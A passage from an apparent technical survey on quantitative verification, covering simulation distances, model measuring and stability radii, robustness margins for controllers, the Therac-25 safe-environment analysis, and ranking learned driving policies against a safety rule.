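The maximum is easy to compute because the program can test one error size at a time. For a size w, it marks the positions where the implementation player can force an error of at least w in the current round. It then marks positions where the implementation player has a move to which every answer either is an error of at least w or leads to a marked position, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The distance is the largest w for which the starting position is marked. (The formula in the 2019 paper requires every answer to lead to a marked position, so it doesn't account for answers that are themselves errors.) The Cantor distance uses the same marking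 and counts the passes. For the cycle b, b, b, a and S1, the marking reaches the starting position on the third pass, so the distance is 1/3.

The maximum lead is harder to compute because the program has to track a running total. Fahrenberg and colleagues guess a bound and check whether the specification player can keep the total within it. They leave open whether a faster method exists.

### Chaining two strategies

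For an implementation I, an intermediate design D and a specification S, the triangle inequality is d(I, S) ≤ d(I, D) + d(D, S). Černý and colleagues prove it by combining a good strategy for D against I with a good strategy for S against D:

1. I emits a label, and the first strategy answers it by following an edge of D, cheating if necessary.
2. The second strategy receives that edge's own label, which differs from I's label if the first strategy cheated, and answers by following an edge of S.
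3. The combined player follows the same edge of S but emits the label that I emitted.

The combined player cheats only in rounds where at least one of the two strategies cheats, so its rate of cheating is at most the sum of theirs. Adding long-run averages is not always valid, because an average may never converge. The proof therefore uses finite-memory strategies, whose penalties eventually repeat.

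For example, let I emit b forever, let D be the cycle b, b, b, a, and let S be S1. Both d(I, D) and d(D, S1) are 1/4. Over four rounds, the first strategy cheats on the fourth b, where D has an a, and the second cheats on the third b. The chained strategy cheats on both, which gives 1/2. The distance from I to S1 is 1/3, so the chained strategy is valid but not optimal.

### Measuring the parts

A system built from ten components with 100 states each can have 10²⁰ joint states, far too many for any of these algorithms. If the specification divides into matching parts, solving ten small games may be enough.

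In an interleaved composition, one component moves at a time. Černý and colleagues prove that the composition's long-run distance is at most the average of its components' distances, weighted by how often each one moves. If one component is at distance 1/4 and makes 80% of the moves, and another is at distance 1/10 and makes the other 20%, the composition is within 0.8 · 0.25 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.22 of its specification. The theorem assumes that each component's share of the moves converges in the long run.

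In a synchronous composition, all components emit the same label at the same time, and the bound is the sum of the distances, here 0.35. With many components, the sum can exceed 1, which makes the bound useless.

The synchronous bound also requires that the specification player can cheat in each part separately. Suppose two components emit b forever. The first component's specification requires an initial a and then permits b or c. The second's permits either endless b's or an a followed by endless c's. Each component is at long-run distance 0, since the first needs one cheat and the second none. When the two specifications must match on every label, only an a followed by endless c's remains. If each cheat must follow one of these joint moves, every b is an error and the distance is 1. The definitions in the 2010 paper, taken literally, permit only joint moves, so the bound can fail.

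### Bounds from smaller models

A system that does not divide into parts can still be made smaller by merging states into groups. An existential abstraction has a move between two groups if any state in the first has such a move to a state in the second. A universal abstraction has the move only if every state in the first group has one. The existential version can do everything the original can, and the original can do everything the universal version can. The triangle inequality then gives

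d(I∀, S∃) ≤ d(I, S) ≤ d(I∃, S∀)

where ∃ and ∀ mark the two kinds of abstraction. For the coverage distance, the two outer terms change places.

Suppose an implementation repeats b, b, b, a and also counts its cycles from 1 to 250 before starting again, which gives it 1,000 states. Merging all states at the same point in the cycle leaves four groups. Both abstractions are then the plain cycle b, b, b, a, so both bounds are 1/4 and the distance is exactly 1/4. The complexity bound falls from about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps to about 55,000. (Černý and colleagues' universal abstraction is stricter, requiring a move between every pair of states in the two groups, and would have no moves at all here. The version above is the one that *Interface Simulation Distances* uses for outputs.)

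Merging states more coarsely gives weaker bounds. If all the states about to emit a b form one group, the existential abstraction can emit b forever, and the upper bound rises to 1/3. The universal abstraction has no move out of that group, so it gives no lower bound. An engineer can stop there if a distance of 1/3 is acceptable. Otherwise, the next step is to split the group and compute the bounds again.

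### Components with inputs and outputs

Ordinary simulation treats all labels alike, which is wrong for a component that exchanges inputs and outputs with others. An implementation must accept every input the specification accepts and produce only outputs the specification permits. *Interface Simulation Distances* therefore uses an alternating game, in which the first player chooses either an input from the specification or an output from the implementation, and the second player must match it in the other system.

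In one example, the specification accepts input a or b, and permits output c or e after a but only c or d after b. The component accepts only a, and can output e. Its simulation distance would be 0, because the specification permits everything the component does. In the alternating game, the first player sends b, which the component cannot accept, and then has the component output e, which the specification forbids after b. Both moves force a cheat, so the distance is 1. Adding the missing input or removing the output e lowers the distance to 1/2.

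Connecting a third component to both the specification and the implementation never increases the interface distance. The second player can use its old strategy for the original component and copy the moves of the new one, which only adds zeros to the sequence of penalties. The theorem requires that neither the specification nor the third component sends an output the other cannot accept. The implementation must share no actions with the third component beyond those the specification shares with it, and cheating must not change the inputs that the third component supplies.

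The first of the paper's two case studies concerns sending a message over an unreliable medium. The specification allows any number of retries, or an abort. One implementation reports failure after one failed attempt and the other after two. Each such report counts as an error of 1 because the specification has "abort" in its place. In the worst case, every attempt fails. The first implementation then makes one error in every four actions (send, transmit, failure notice, report) and the second makes one in six, so the distances are 1/4 and 1/6. Connecting both systems to a medium that never fails twice in a row lowers the distances to 1/8 and 0.

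The second case study compares two codes that encode two bits as five. The specification always delivers the right message, and at most one bit flips in each transmission. The first code can detect a flip but not correct it. Its distance from the specification is 1/7 because it may output an error message once in every seven actions. The second code corrects the flip, so its distance is 0. The paper gives these two values the other way round, which contradicts its statement that the second code performs better. If several bits can flip in the same transmission, the two codes have the same distance.

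## Measuring how much change a system tolerates

The distances so far compare two given systems. Model measuring starts with one system and its specification, and finds how far the system can change before the verdict on it changes. *From Model Checking to Model Measuring* (Henzinger and Otop, 2013) motivates the problem with the TCP handshake, which opens a connection between two computers. The client sends a SYN packet, the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client answers with an ACK. A model checker can prove that the handshake finishes if the channel delivers every packet, but real channels lose some. An engineer can add particular faults to the model, such as the loss of the first SYN-ACK, but may overlook others. Alternatively, the engineer can assume that if the computers send infinitely many packets, infinitely many arrive, but this assumption may be too weak to guarantee that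 the handshake finishes. Model measuring allows any packet to be lost and computes how many losses it takes to break the protocol.

Alur, Etessami and colleagues (1999) had earlier used the term "model measuring" for a different problem. *Parametric temporal logic for "model measuring"* covers formulas with an unknown time bound, such as "a response follows every request within x steps". Its algorithms find the best x for a given system and need at most polynomial memory, like ordinary model checking for linear temporal logic. Henzinger and Otop instead fix the specification and vary the system.

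### The stability radius

We need a distance from the original system M to every altered system. A similarity measure defines this distance by assigning each trace a value, which is 0 for the traces of M. The distance of an altered system from M is the highest value among its traces, or the supremum if there is no highest. A system made only by removing traces from M therefore has distance 0. This is harmless because a system satisfies a specification of this kind when all its traces do, so removing traces cannot cause a violation.

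The stability radius r of a specification P in M has three cases:

- If every trace of M satisfies P, r is the largest number such that every system at a distance below r also satisfies P.
- If every trace of M violates P, r is the largest number such that every system at a distance below r also violates P on all its traces.
- If M has both good and bad traces, r is 0.

Henzinger and Otop convert the radius r into a measure between 0 and 1. The measure is 1 − 2^(−r−1) in the first case, 2^(−r−1) in the second and 1/2 in the third. A measure of 1 means that no finite change can make the system violate the specification.

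For example, suppose a trace's distance from M is the number of labels one must replace to turn it into a trace of M, and the specification is S1's rule that there are never more than two b's in a row.

| System M | Radius | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Emits only a's | 3 | 0.9375 |
| I2, never two b's in a row | 1 | 0.75 |
| Repeats b, b, a | 1 | 0.75 |
| Emits any mixture of a's and b's | 0 | 0.5 |
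| Emits b, b, b once, then only a's | 1 | 0.25 |
| Emits b for ever | infinite | 0 |

The first and third systems have the same robustness distance from S1 but different stability radii, because the stability radius counts the total number of faults, as the masking distance does. It takes three wrong labels to break the system that emits only a's.

The measure is less useful for comparing incorrect systems. The system that emits any mixture of a's and b's can break the rule at every opportunity, but it scores higher than the one that breaks it once. Every system with both good and bad traces scores 1/2, no matter how bad the bad traces are. The second case is more informative if we average the replacements over the long run instead of summing them. The system that emits b forever then has radius 1/3, and the cycle b, b, b, a has radius 1/4. These values equal their correctness distances.

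Unlike the refinement distance, this measure works well with conjunction. If a system satisfies a safety rule and a speed rule, its measure for both together is the smaller of the separate measures, since breaking either rule breaks the pair. Henzinger and Otop state this for all systems, but it can fail for those that break the rules. Suppose a system emits c for ever, one rule requires the first label to be a, and another requires the second label to be a. Satisfying either rule alone takes one replacement, which gives a measure of 1/4, but satisfying both takes two, which gives 1/8.

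### Finding the cheapest violation

Ordinary model checking can treat a specification as a search for counterexamples. It builds one automaton that accepts the traces of the system and another that accepts every violating trace, combines them, and checks whether any trace passes both. Model measuring makes one change to this procedure, which is to replace the first automaton with a weighted one:

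1. Build a weighted automaton that assigns each trace its cost under the similarity measure.
2. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the specification.
3. Combine the two, taking the costs from the first.
4. Find the lowest cost of any trace that the combined automaton accepts.

For a correct system, that lowest cost is the stability radius. If it is 4, every system at a distance below 4 satisfies the specification, because all its traces cost less than 4 and no violating trace does. A system whose only trace is a violating trace of cost 4 is at distance 4 and violates the specification.

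An example is a protocol that sends a message up to four times. Each attempt appears in the trace as "delivered" or "lost". After a delivery the protocol stays idle, and after a fourth loss it emits "abort" forever. Over a reliable channel, its only trace is one "delivered" followed by idling. Each loss has weight 1 and every other step has weight 0. The specification requires the message to arrive.

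The violation automaton accepts any trace without "delivered". In the combined automaton, the only step available after zero, one, two or three losses is another "lost", which costs 1. After the fourth loss, the protocol emits "abort" at no further cost. The only violating trace is therefore four losses followed by endless aborts. It costs 4, so the radius is 4 and the measure is 1 − 2^(−5) = 0.96875.

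The protocol tolerates only three losses, but its radius is 4. A radius of 4 guarantees correctness for systems at a distance strictly below 4, and since losses come in whole numbers, those systems have at most three. Replacing "below" with "at most" in the definition would still give a supremum of 4, because limits of 3.9 and 3.99 also admit only three losses. By Henzinger and Otop's definition, the radius is the smallest number of lost packets that breaks the system, although they informally call it the maximal number that the system tolerates.

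### Totals and rates

The similarity measure can add up costs in any of the usual ways, but the choice must suit the specification. Suppose the protocol now sends messages one after another forever. Each attempt takes one step, and after four losses the protocol takes one step to report the failure before moving on to the next message.

| Specification | Radius by plain sum | Radius by long-run average |
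|---|---|---|
| Every message arrives | 4 | 0 |
| Messages never stop arriving | infinite | 4/5 |

Four losses are enough to lose one message, and if the channel then works perfectly, the long-run average of losses is 0. Measured by this average, the first specification therefore has a radius of 0, however many retries the protocol makes. To break the second specification, the channel must lose every attempt from some point on. This means four losses in every five steps, so no finite total of losses is enough.

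Henzinger and Otop describe the radius under the long-run average as the highest ratio of lost packets that the system tolerates. This measure suits liveness rules like the second one. But a few faults can break a safety rule such as S1 at any time, so its radius under the long-run average is 0. The radius is also 0 under a discounted sum, because the faults can come so late that they add almost nothing to the total. The plain sum works better for such rules.

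### Describing changes with a hypervisor

An engineer still has to write the weighted automaton. Editing the model by hand is error-prone, since real models are complicated. One could instead define the weight of a trace by comparing it, label by label, with the traces of the original model. That works for wrong labels, but not for lost packets. After a loss, the two computers may enter states they never reach over a reliable channel, and their later behaviour resembles no trace of the original model. An automaton that assigned a weight to such a trace by comparison would have to contain a copy of the model.

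Henzinger and Otop solve this with a hypervisor, a small automaton that runs alongside the model. In its idle state, the hypervisor leaves the model's moves unchanged and adds no weight. In any other state, it substitutes different moves and may add weight for them. The hypervisor and the model together form another weighted automaton, so the same algorithm applies.

A hypervisor needs only two states to model lost packets. Suppose the two parties communicate through a shared variable. In the loss state, the model makes its ordinary move, and the hypervisor then restores the variable to its old value. The sender continues as if it had sent the packet, but the receiver receives nothing new. A similar hypervisor could let an intruder forge packets, and the radius would then count forgeries.

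To delete a label, the hypervisor keeps the model in its current state while the label passes, which counts as one change. Other hypervisors insert a label, replace one, or swap two neighbours. Applying all four in sequence gives the edit distance, the smallest number of such changes that turns a trace into one the model permits. This is useful for systems whose labels are shifted relative to the specification, such as the one that alternates b, a where its specification alternates a, b. Its correctness distance is 1, but its edit distance is a single deletion for the whole infinite run.

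Some sensible similarity measures don't fit the method. Suppose the only permitted changes are swaps of neighbouring labels, and only certain pairs may swap. For any one trace, a program can count the swaps in polynomial time. But a label may have to move past any number of others, and no finite-memory automaton can track that. Henzinger and Otop prove that for some models and some sets of permitted swaps, no algorithm can decide whether the measure is 1. Delays are easier to handle. *Nested Weighted Automata* (2015) introduces a more expressive kind of weighted automaton and uses it to measure packet delays. The engineer first relaxes the model so that each packet arrives after some finite delay, and the similarity measure assigns a value to each trace of the relaxed model.

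The framework also covers several older notions of robustness. Henzinger and Otop state that the robustness distance is one of them, and that for a suitable similarity measure it equals one minus the measure. As written, this equality cannot hold for every system. A correct system has a measure of at least 1/2, so one minus its measure is at most 1/2, but the robustness distance from I2 to S1 is 2/3. The two quantities can match only on a different scale.

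Averaging the faults does not give the robustness distance either. In the robustness game, the specification player decides when faults may occur and can spread them out, whereas the stability radius allows them at the worst possible moments. The Hamming code corrects one flip in every block of seven, which gives it a robustness distance of 6/7. Two flips in one block defeat it, and if no others follow, the long-run average number of flips is 0, so its stability radius under that measure is also 0. A similarity measure that reproduces the robustness distance must depend on when faults may occur as well as how many there are.

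### What the computation costs

For the specifications so far, which concern single traces, the algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the two automata, whether the weights are summed, maximised, discounted or averaged. The combined automaton is no larger than the product of the two, and finding its minimum-weight trace is simpler than solving a simulation game because there is no opponent. When the weights are simply summed, this is a shortest-path problem. Translating a formula of linear temporal logic into an automaton can make it exponentially longer, but this also happens in ordinary model checking.

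Branching-time specifications concern the choices open to a system, for example that it can always return to its starting state. For these, the method uses automata that read trees instead of traces, and it still takes time polynomial in the size of the automata if the weights are small. But for CTL, the standard logic for such specifications, model measuring takes time exponential in the length of the formula, whereas ordinary model checking takes time proportional to it.

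Henzinger and Otop show that this is unavoidable, because model measuring has to account for every system within a given distance, not only the one a model checker would examine. Their argument uses a similarity measure that gives a finite distance to every system with exactly two possible moves at each step. The measure of a formula is then below 1 exactly when some such system violates the formula. Computing the measure therefore settles whether the formula's negation is satisfiable, which is an EXPTIME-complete problem.

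### Physical quantities

*Model Measuring for Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Otop, 2014) extends the idea to systems that combine discrete steps with continuous quantities. Its first example is a monitor that must keep the water in a tank between 0 and 13 units. The level rises by 1 per time unit when the pump is on and falls by 2 when it is off. The monitor switches the pump off at level 10 and on at level 5, but each switch can take up to 2 time units to take effect. The level can therefore rise to 10 + 2 = 12 and fall to 5 − 2 · 2 = 1.

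If the delay were L, the level would range from 5 − 2L to 10 + L. The tank runs dry first, once L exceeds 2.5. The delay can grow by 0.5, so the stability radius is 0.5 and the measure is 1 − 2^(−1.5), or about 0.65. Recording time in units a tenth as long would give the same tank a radius of 5 and a measure of about 0.98. Measures can therefore be compared only if they use the same similarity measure and units. The monitor's 0.65 and the retry protocol's 0.97 do not show which system is more robust.

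The method requires that raising the parameter (here, the extra delay) only adds behaviour. Without this restriction, finding suitable parameter values soon becomes undecidable. With it, Henzinger and Otop give algorithms that use polynomial memory for two large classes of hybrid systems. They compute the exact result for one class and approximate it to any chosen precision for the other.

Changing a number in a model can also make the model wrong. In another of their examples, a scheduler gives each process 10 time units to run, which is exactly enough for its instructions. If an engineer shortens the slice to 7, an instruction that starts at time 5 and takes 3 units runs until time 8. The next process starts at time 7, so the model has two processes running on a single processor for one unit. The original model had the same flaw, but it had no effect while the instructions exactly filled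 the slice. A radius computed from such a model would be based on behavior that a single processor cannot produce.

*Model measuring for discrete and hybrid systems* (Henzinger and Otop, 2017) brings the two lines of work together and adds a related problem, model repair, which is to find restrictions under which a system that violates its specification would satisfy it.

### Margins for controllers

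Control engineers want to know how large a disturbance a controller can withstand. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) answers this for controllers that a program derives from a specification. The program divides the physical system's possible states into a finite number of cells and chooses a few possible inputs, such as accelerations. For each cell and input, it computes a region containing every state the system could reach in one step. It then finds inputs that make the system meet the specification no matter which states in those regions it reaches.

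The margin of a cell and an input is the largest distance by which this region can expand in every direction and still lie inside a target set, which depends on the specification. For safety, the target set is the set of all states from which the controller can keep the system safe. For reachability, where the system must arrive at a goal, the program works backwards from the goal in layers. Each step must lead to a lower layer, so the target set is the next layer down, which includes all the layers below it. Ait Si and colleagues define similar sets for specifications that require the system to reach a region and stay there, or to return to a region repeatedly.

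An earlier margin by the same three researchers, from 2025, does not depend on the specification. It requires the disturbed system to stay within the cells that the undisturbed one can reach. This preserves a simulation relation between the finite model and the physical system, so the margin protects every specification at once, but it rules out many harmless disturbances.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional system has safe states from 0 to 6, cells 1 unit wide, and a next state between 3.2 and 3.6. That region falls inside the cell from 3 to 4, so the older margin is 0.2, the distance to the nearer edge of the cell. The new margin is 2.4, the distance from 3.6 to the edge of the safe set at 6. If the cells were only 0.25 wide, the region would touch the three cells between 3 and 3.75, and the older margin would fall to 0.15, while the new margin would stay the same. In general, the new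 margin is never smaller than the older one, because the cells that the undisturbed system can reach always lie inside the target set.

The first test system is a double integrator, a point that moves along a line under a controlled acceleration. Its position must stay between 0 and 6 and its velocity between −6 and 6. The margins are in addition to the small disturbances already in the model. The largest margins with five possible inputs were as follows.

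| Number of cells | Margin that preserves simulation | Margin for the safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.118 | 0.899 |
| 3,200 | 0.056 | 0.975 |
| 6,400 | 0.056 | 1.35 |
| 12,800 | 0.031 | 1.5 |

Smaller cells reduce the older margin, as in the one-dimensional example, but increase the new one. With the finest division, the new margin is 48 times as large as the older one. Across all the settings Ait Si and colleagues tried, the ratio ranged from about 6 to 54, although their text gives 7 to 48.

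These figures are the best values over all states and inputs. With 12,800 cells, the new margin ranges from 0 to 1.5 and is lowest near the edge of the safe set, where any disturbance may be too much. A stability radius has to hold everywhere, so it would depend on the smallest margin along the system's path. Treating 1.5 as the disturbance that the controller can always withstand would greatly overestimate its tolerance.

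The second example is a wheeled robot that must avoid two obstacles and keep returning to a region in the corner of a 10-by-10 area. The model has 720,000 cells, and the whole computation took between five and six minutes. The margins ranged from 0 to 0.7, with a mean of only 0.0794. They are in addition to the disturbances of up to 0.05 that the model already allowed for.

Ait Si and colleagues prove that their threshold is sharp in a limited sense. Below it, the program would derive exactly the same controller for the disturbed system, so the guarantee carries over. Above it, at least one step of the derivation changes and the guarantee no longer applies, although the controller may still work. In the simulations, when the disturbances exceeded the threshold, the point left the controller's safe set after two steps and the robot ran into an obstacle.

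### A set of safe environments instead of a number

Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, argue for describing robustness as a set of environments rather than a number. A number requires someone to assign a weight to each kind of change, and those weights come from outside the system. They start from a model of how the environment should behave, add extra moves to it, and check whether the system still keeps its safety rule. This gives all the largest sets of extra moves that are safe. System A is at least as robust as system B if every safe set for B fits inside a safe set for A.

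They apply this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with a design flaw that caused overdoses, several of them fatal. A nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for an electron beam, presses enter, waits for the machine to report that the beam is ready, and presses "b" to fire. An X-ray is safe only if a component called the flattener has rotated into place. If the nurse follows the procedure, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, meet this requirement, and an ordinary model checker passes both.

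Comparing the safe sets shows that the Therac-20 is strictly more robust than its successor, the Therac-25. The Therac-20 stays safe if the nurse types "e", moves back with the up arrow and types "x" instead. On the Therac-25, the same keystrokes let the nurse fire the X-ray before the flattener is in place. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the model of the terminal so that it ignores the keyboard from the "beam ready" message until the flattener is in place. This made the Therac-25 exactly as robust as the Therac-20.

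A single number would have ranked the two machines, but it would not have identified the keystrokes that mattered, and computing it would have required assigning a weight to pressing the up arrow. Safe sets, however, do not always rank systems. If each of two systems tolerates a disturbance that the other does not, neither is more robust, and an engineer choosing between them has to decide which disturbances matter more, which is a way of weighting them.

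The sets also take much more computation, and the method covers only safety rules. In the worst case, the computation time grows exponentially with the product of the sizes of the environment, the controller and the safety rule. With a shortcut that skips redundant cases, a prototype took about five seconds to analyse the faulty Therac-25 and two seconds to analyse a medical pump with 105 controller states. Without the shortcut, both analyses exceeded the five-minute limit. A million-state model of a trained policy would be far larger than any of these.

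Model measuring can provide some of the same detail, because its algorithm can return the violating trace closest to the model along with the radius. For the retry protocol, that trace is four losses in a row. It shows the engineer one way the system breaks, but not which changes are safe.

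## Ranking learned policies step by step

Suppose an engineer has trained several policies to drive the same vehicle and wants to know which fits S1 best. The vehicle has two commands. The label b now stands for a step at full speed and a for a step on the brake, so S1 forbids more than two steps at full speed in a row. There are four candidates:

- P1 repeats b, b, b, a.
- P2 repeats b, b, a with probability 0.9 and otherwise emits b for ever. The draw happens once, at the start of the run.
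- P3 always brakes.
- P4 emits b, b, b, a once and then repeats b, b, a.

To rank learned policies, the engineer fixes the labels, combines each policy with its environment, obtains a finite model, chooses a distance, computes or estimates it, and compares the results. A mistake at any step can change the ranking.

### From a policy to a finite model

The specification can refer only to behaviour that the labels record. If a logger records every second step, starting with the second, P1's log is b, a, b, a, and P1 appears to satisfy S1. If the logger starts with the first step, the log contains only b's, and P1 appears never to brake. A label can also describe the wrong event. If b and a record the policy's commands, the engineer will not notice a brake that fails to respond.

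The next step is to combine the policy with its environment. Checking the network one input at a time is not enough, because full speed is legal at some moments and not at others, so no single decision breaks S1. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this kind of check "step-wise" and report that its tools are the most mature. They also warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors compound.

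The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. In each state, certain actions are available, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next states. A labelling function records what holds in each state. (Labels in S1 belong to moves instead, but a state can simply store the label of the move that led to it.) Once a policy chooses the actions, only chance remains, and the result is a Markov chain. If the policy itself randomises, the probability of going from state s to state s′ is

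P(s, s′) = Σ over actions a of π(a | s) · Tr(s, a)(s′)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, and Tr(s, a)(s′) is the probability that a then leads to s′. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses chains of this kind, which merge the two sources of chance. P2's bad branch might come from the policy's own random choice or from a brake sensor that fails on one trip in ten. The chain is the same in both cases, so a ranking applies to policies in a particular environment and may not hold in another.

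The states of the chain must contain everything that affects later behaviour. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, notes that a policy acts on observations rather than the underlying states, so it acts the same way in any two states that produce the same observation. P1, P2 and P4 all have to keep track of their position in a cycle. If the observation doesn't show that position, the policy must store it in memory, and the model must include that memory. For policies that use a recurrent network as memory, Marzari and colleagues point out that the usual approximations allow memory contents that no real history could produce.

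If the environment is small enough, a program can build the chain exactly. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC does this. It starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for every new state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same procedure to a language model that chooses each action from the current state alone. Even an exact model contains modelling decisions. For example, when a network selects an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, so a vehicle that handles this case differently follows a different policy from the one the tool checked.

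Larger environments require abstraction, which can make a correct policy look bad. If a program merges the two full-speed states of a policy that repeats b, b, a, the resulting model can stay at full speed forever and has a correctness distance of 1/3.

A model learned from recorded runs can make a policy look better or worse than it is. Ten runs of P2 have a 35% chance of all being clean, in which case the engineer will model P2 as the harmless cycle b, b, a. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad branch, and about 3,000 if the branch's probability is one in a thousand. A model with too little memory causes the opposite error. If the engineer records only how often each label follows each other label, the cycle b, b, a becomes a chain that always accelerates after braking and brakes half the time after a full-speed step. This chain can produce any number of b's in a row.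 Its expected error rate is 2/21, or nearly 0.1, and it is certain to break the rule eventually, although the real policy never does.

### Choosing what to compute

*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2010) separates the choice of how to score a single run from the choice of how to combine the scores of all possible runs. The correctness distance scores each run by its long-run rate of errors and takes the worst score. The expected error rate scores runs the same way but averages the scores, weighted by the runs' probabilities. The satisfaction probability gives a run 1 if it keeps the rule and 0 if it does not, then takes the same weighted average.

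For S1, a program can compute all three by tracking how many b's have occurred since the last a, which at most triples the number of states. For the error rates, a third b incurs a penalty of 1 and resets the count to 0. This is the specification player's best strategy, so a run's average penalty is its error rate. For the satisfaction probability, a third b leads to a failure state, and the program computes the probability of never reaching it. But Marzari and colleagues note that for rules written in temporal logic, the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

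Counting how often a policy chooses the same action as a known good policy takes less computation, but a high count does not guarantee that the policy follows the rule. In one of Gross's experiments, a language model edited a network's weights to make it match a dataset of optimal actions. The network's accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met its safety requirement.

Estimates from runs also depend on run length. P4 makes one error in its first ten steps, a rate of 0.1, while its long-run rate is 0. P1 makes two errors in ten steps, a rate of 0.2, while its long-run rate is 1/4.

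### The four policies under S1

P1 has only one run. The third b of each cycle is an error, so both error rates are 1/4. P1 already breaks the rule at step three, so the satisfaction probability is 0. Making the run legal would require changing a label in every cycle, so the stability radius is infinite. This gives a scaled measure of 0 for a system that always breaks its specification. P1 spends three of every four steps at full speed.

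P2 makes no errors on its good branch and one every three steps on its bad branch. The correctness distance is 1/3, the error rate on the bad branch. The expected error rate is 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 1/3 = 1/30. The satisfaction probability is 0.9, the probability of the good branch. Since P2 has both good and bad traces, its scaled measure is 1/2. Its average share of steps at full speed is 0.9 · 2/3 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.7.

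P3 makes no errors and satisfies S1 with probability 1. Three labels must change to make it break the rule, which gives a scaled measure of 0.9375. It spends no time at full speed.

P4 makes one error at step three and none afterwards, so both long-run rates are 0. But that error occurs in every run, so the satisfaction probability is also 0. Changing the third b to an a makes the run legal, so the radius is 1, and the measure is 2⁻² = 0.25. In the long run, P4 spends two of every three steps at full speed.

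| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness distance (lower is better) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error rate (lower is better) | 1/4 | 1/30 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfaction probability (higher is better) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Scaled model measure, counting changed labels (higher is better) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 0.25 |
| Share of steps at full speed | 3/4 | 0.7 | 0 | 2/3 |

No two rows rank the policies in the same order. P4 ties for first on both error rates but ties for last on satisfaction probability. P2 is last on correctness distance but second on satisfaction probability.

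The correctness distance is the right choice when the engineer does not trust the probability of 0.9, or when an attacker could trigger the bad branch. It ranks P2 below P1 because the worst run of P2 has more errors per step.

The expected error rate suits the owner of a large fleet for whom every error costs about the same. It ranks P2 well ahead of P1, but P2's expected rate of 1/30 is an average that no individual vehicle has. In a fleet of 1,000, about 900 vehicles would make no errors and about 100 would drive at full speed forever.

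If three steps at full speed are enough to cause a crash, the satisfaction probability matters most. P1 and P4 are then equally bad because both crash at step three. P4's later good behaviour is irrelevant because it would come after the crash.

The scaled measure is useful for repairs because it shows that P4 is one changed label away from a legal run, while no finite number of changes would fix P1. It is less useful for P2, which would score 0.5 whether its bad branch had a probability of one half or one in a million. Henzinger and Otop say they use "quantitative" in a non-probabilistic sense.

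### A vehicle that never moves

P3 ranks first or ties for first on all four compliance measures, yet it is useless as a driver. The engineer therefore also needs a measure of what the policy accomplishes.

The coverage distance would again rank P3 first. P3 scores 2/3, while P1, P2 and P4 score 1, because S1 can always emit a label other than the next one in their fixed cycles. Coverage suits a component whose users need all the options in the specification, such as a server that must accept every kind of request. A driving policy is supposed to choose among the options, so a measure of the task itself works better here.

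Ranking policies only by their share of steps at full speed favors policies that break S1. A policy that obeys S1 must brake at least once every three steps, so its long-run share cannot exceed 2/3. P1 and P2 rank highest only because they break this rule.

One solution is to set a minimum standard of compliance and then compare task performance among the policies that meet it. The result depends on the standard:

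| Requirement | Policies that meet it | Fastest of these |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability at least 0.9 | P2, P3 | P2 |
| Satisfaction probability at least 0.95 | P3 | P3 |
| Expected error rate at most 0.01 | P3, P4 | P4 |

A policy that repeated b, b, a from the start would meet all three requirements with a full-speed share of 2/3. It would beat P3 in the second row and tie with P4 in the third. P2 would still be slightly faster in the first row, at 0.7, but only because it sometimes breaks the rule. The engineer might therefore do better to correct P4's first cycle than to choose among the four.

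It also helps to know the best value that any policy could achieve. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, gives an example from a board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A policy that maximises the chance of winning the game picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.773. The best policy for picking cherries does so with probability 0.912, so 0.773 should be compared with 0.912 rather than with 1.

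### Why chance matters

P2 ranks last by correctness distance because the simulation game treats P2's random draw as a choice. Černý and colleagues designed the game for systems without probabilities, so P2's distance would still be 1/3 if the bad branch had a probability of one in a billion.

The problem is worse for policies that randomise at every step. Suppose a policy chooses full speed with probability p at each step, independently of the past. For every p between 0 and 1, its correctness distance is 1/3, because the implementation player can choose full speed for ever. Its satisfaction probability is 0, because three b's in a row are bound to occur eventually. Only the expected error rate depends on p. In the long run, the counts 0, 1 and 2 occur in the proportions 1 : p : p², and an error occurs when the count is 2 and the policy chooses full speed again. The rate is therefore

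p³ / (1 + p + p²)

This is about 0.07 for p = 0.5, 0.0009 for p = 0.1 and one in a million for p = 0.01. Many trained networks give every action a nonzero probability, so neither the correctness distance nor the satisfaction probability over an endless run can rank them under a rule like S1. One option is to compute the satisfaction probability over a fixed number of steps. With p = 0.1, the policy has about a 92% chance of keeping the rule for 100 steps. Another option is to make the network always take its most probable action, but this ranks the modified policy, not the original.

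Comparing worst cases can also miss differences between correct systems. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a controller grants a resource to one of two clients at a time. If both clients request it at every step, one always has to wait, and no controller can do better than alternate. A controller that alternates regardless of the requests therefore has the same worst case as one that grants each request at once and alternates only when both clients ask. Averaging over the possible requests shows that the second is better, but averaging requires a probability distribution for the requests, and a wrong distribution can give a wrong ranking.

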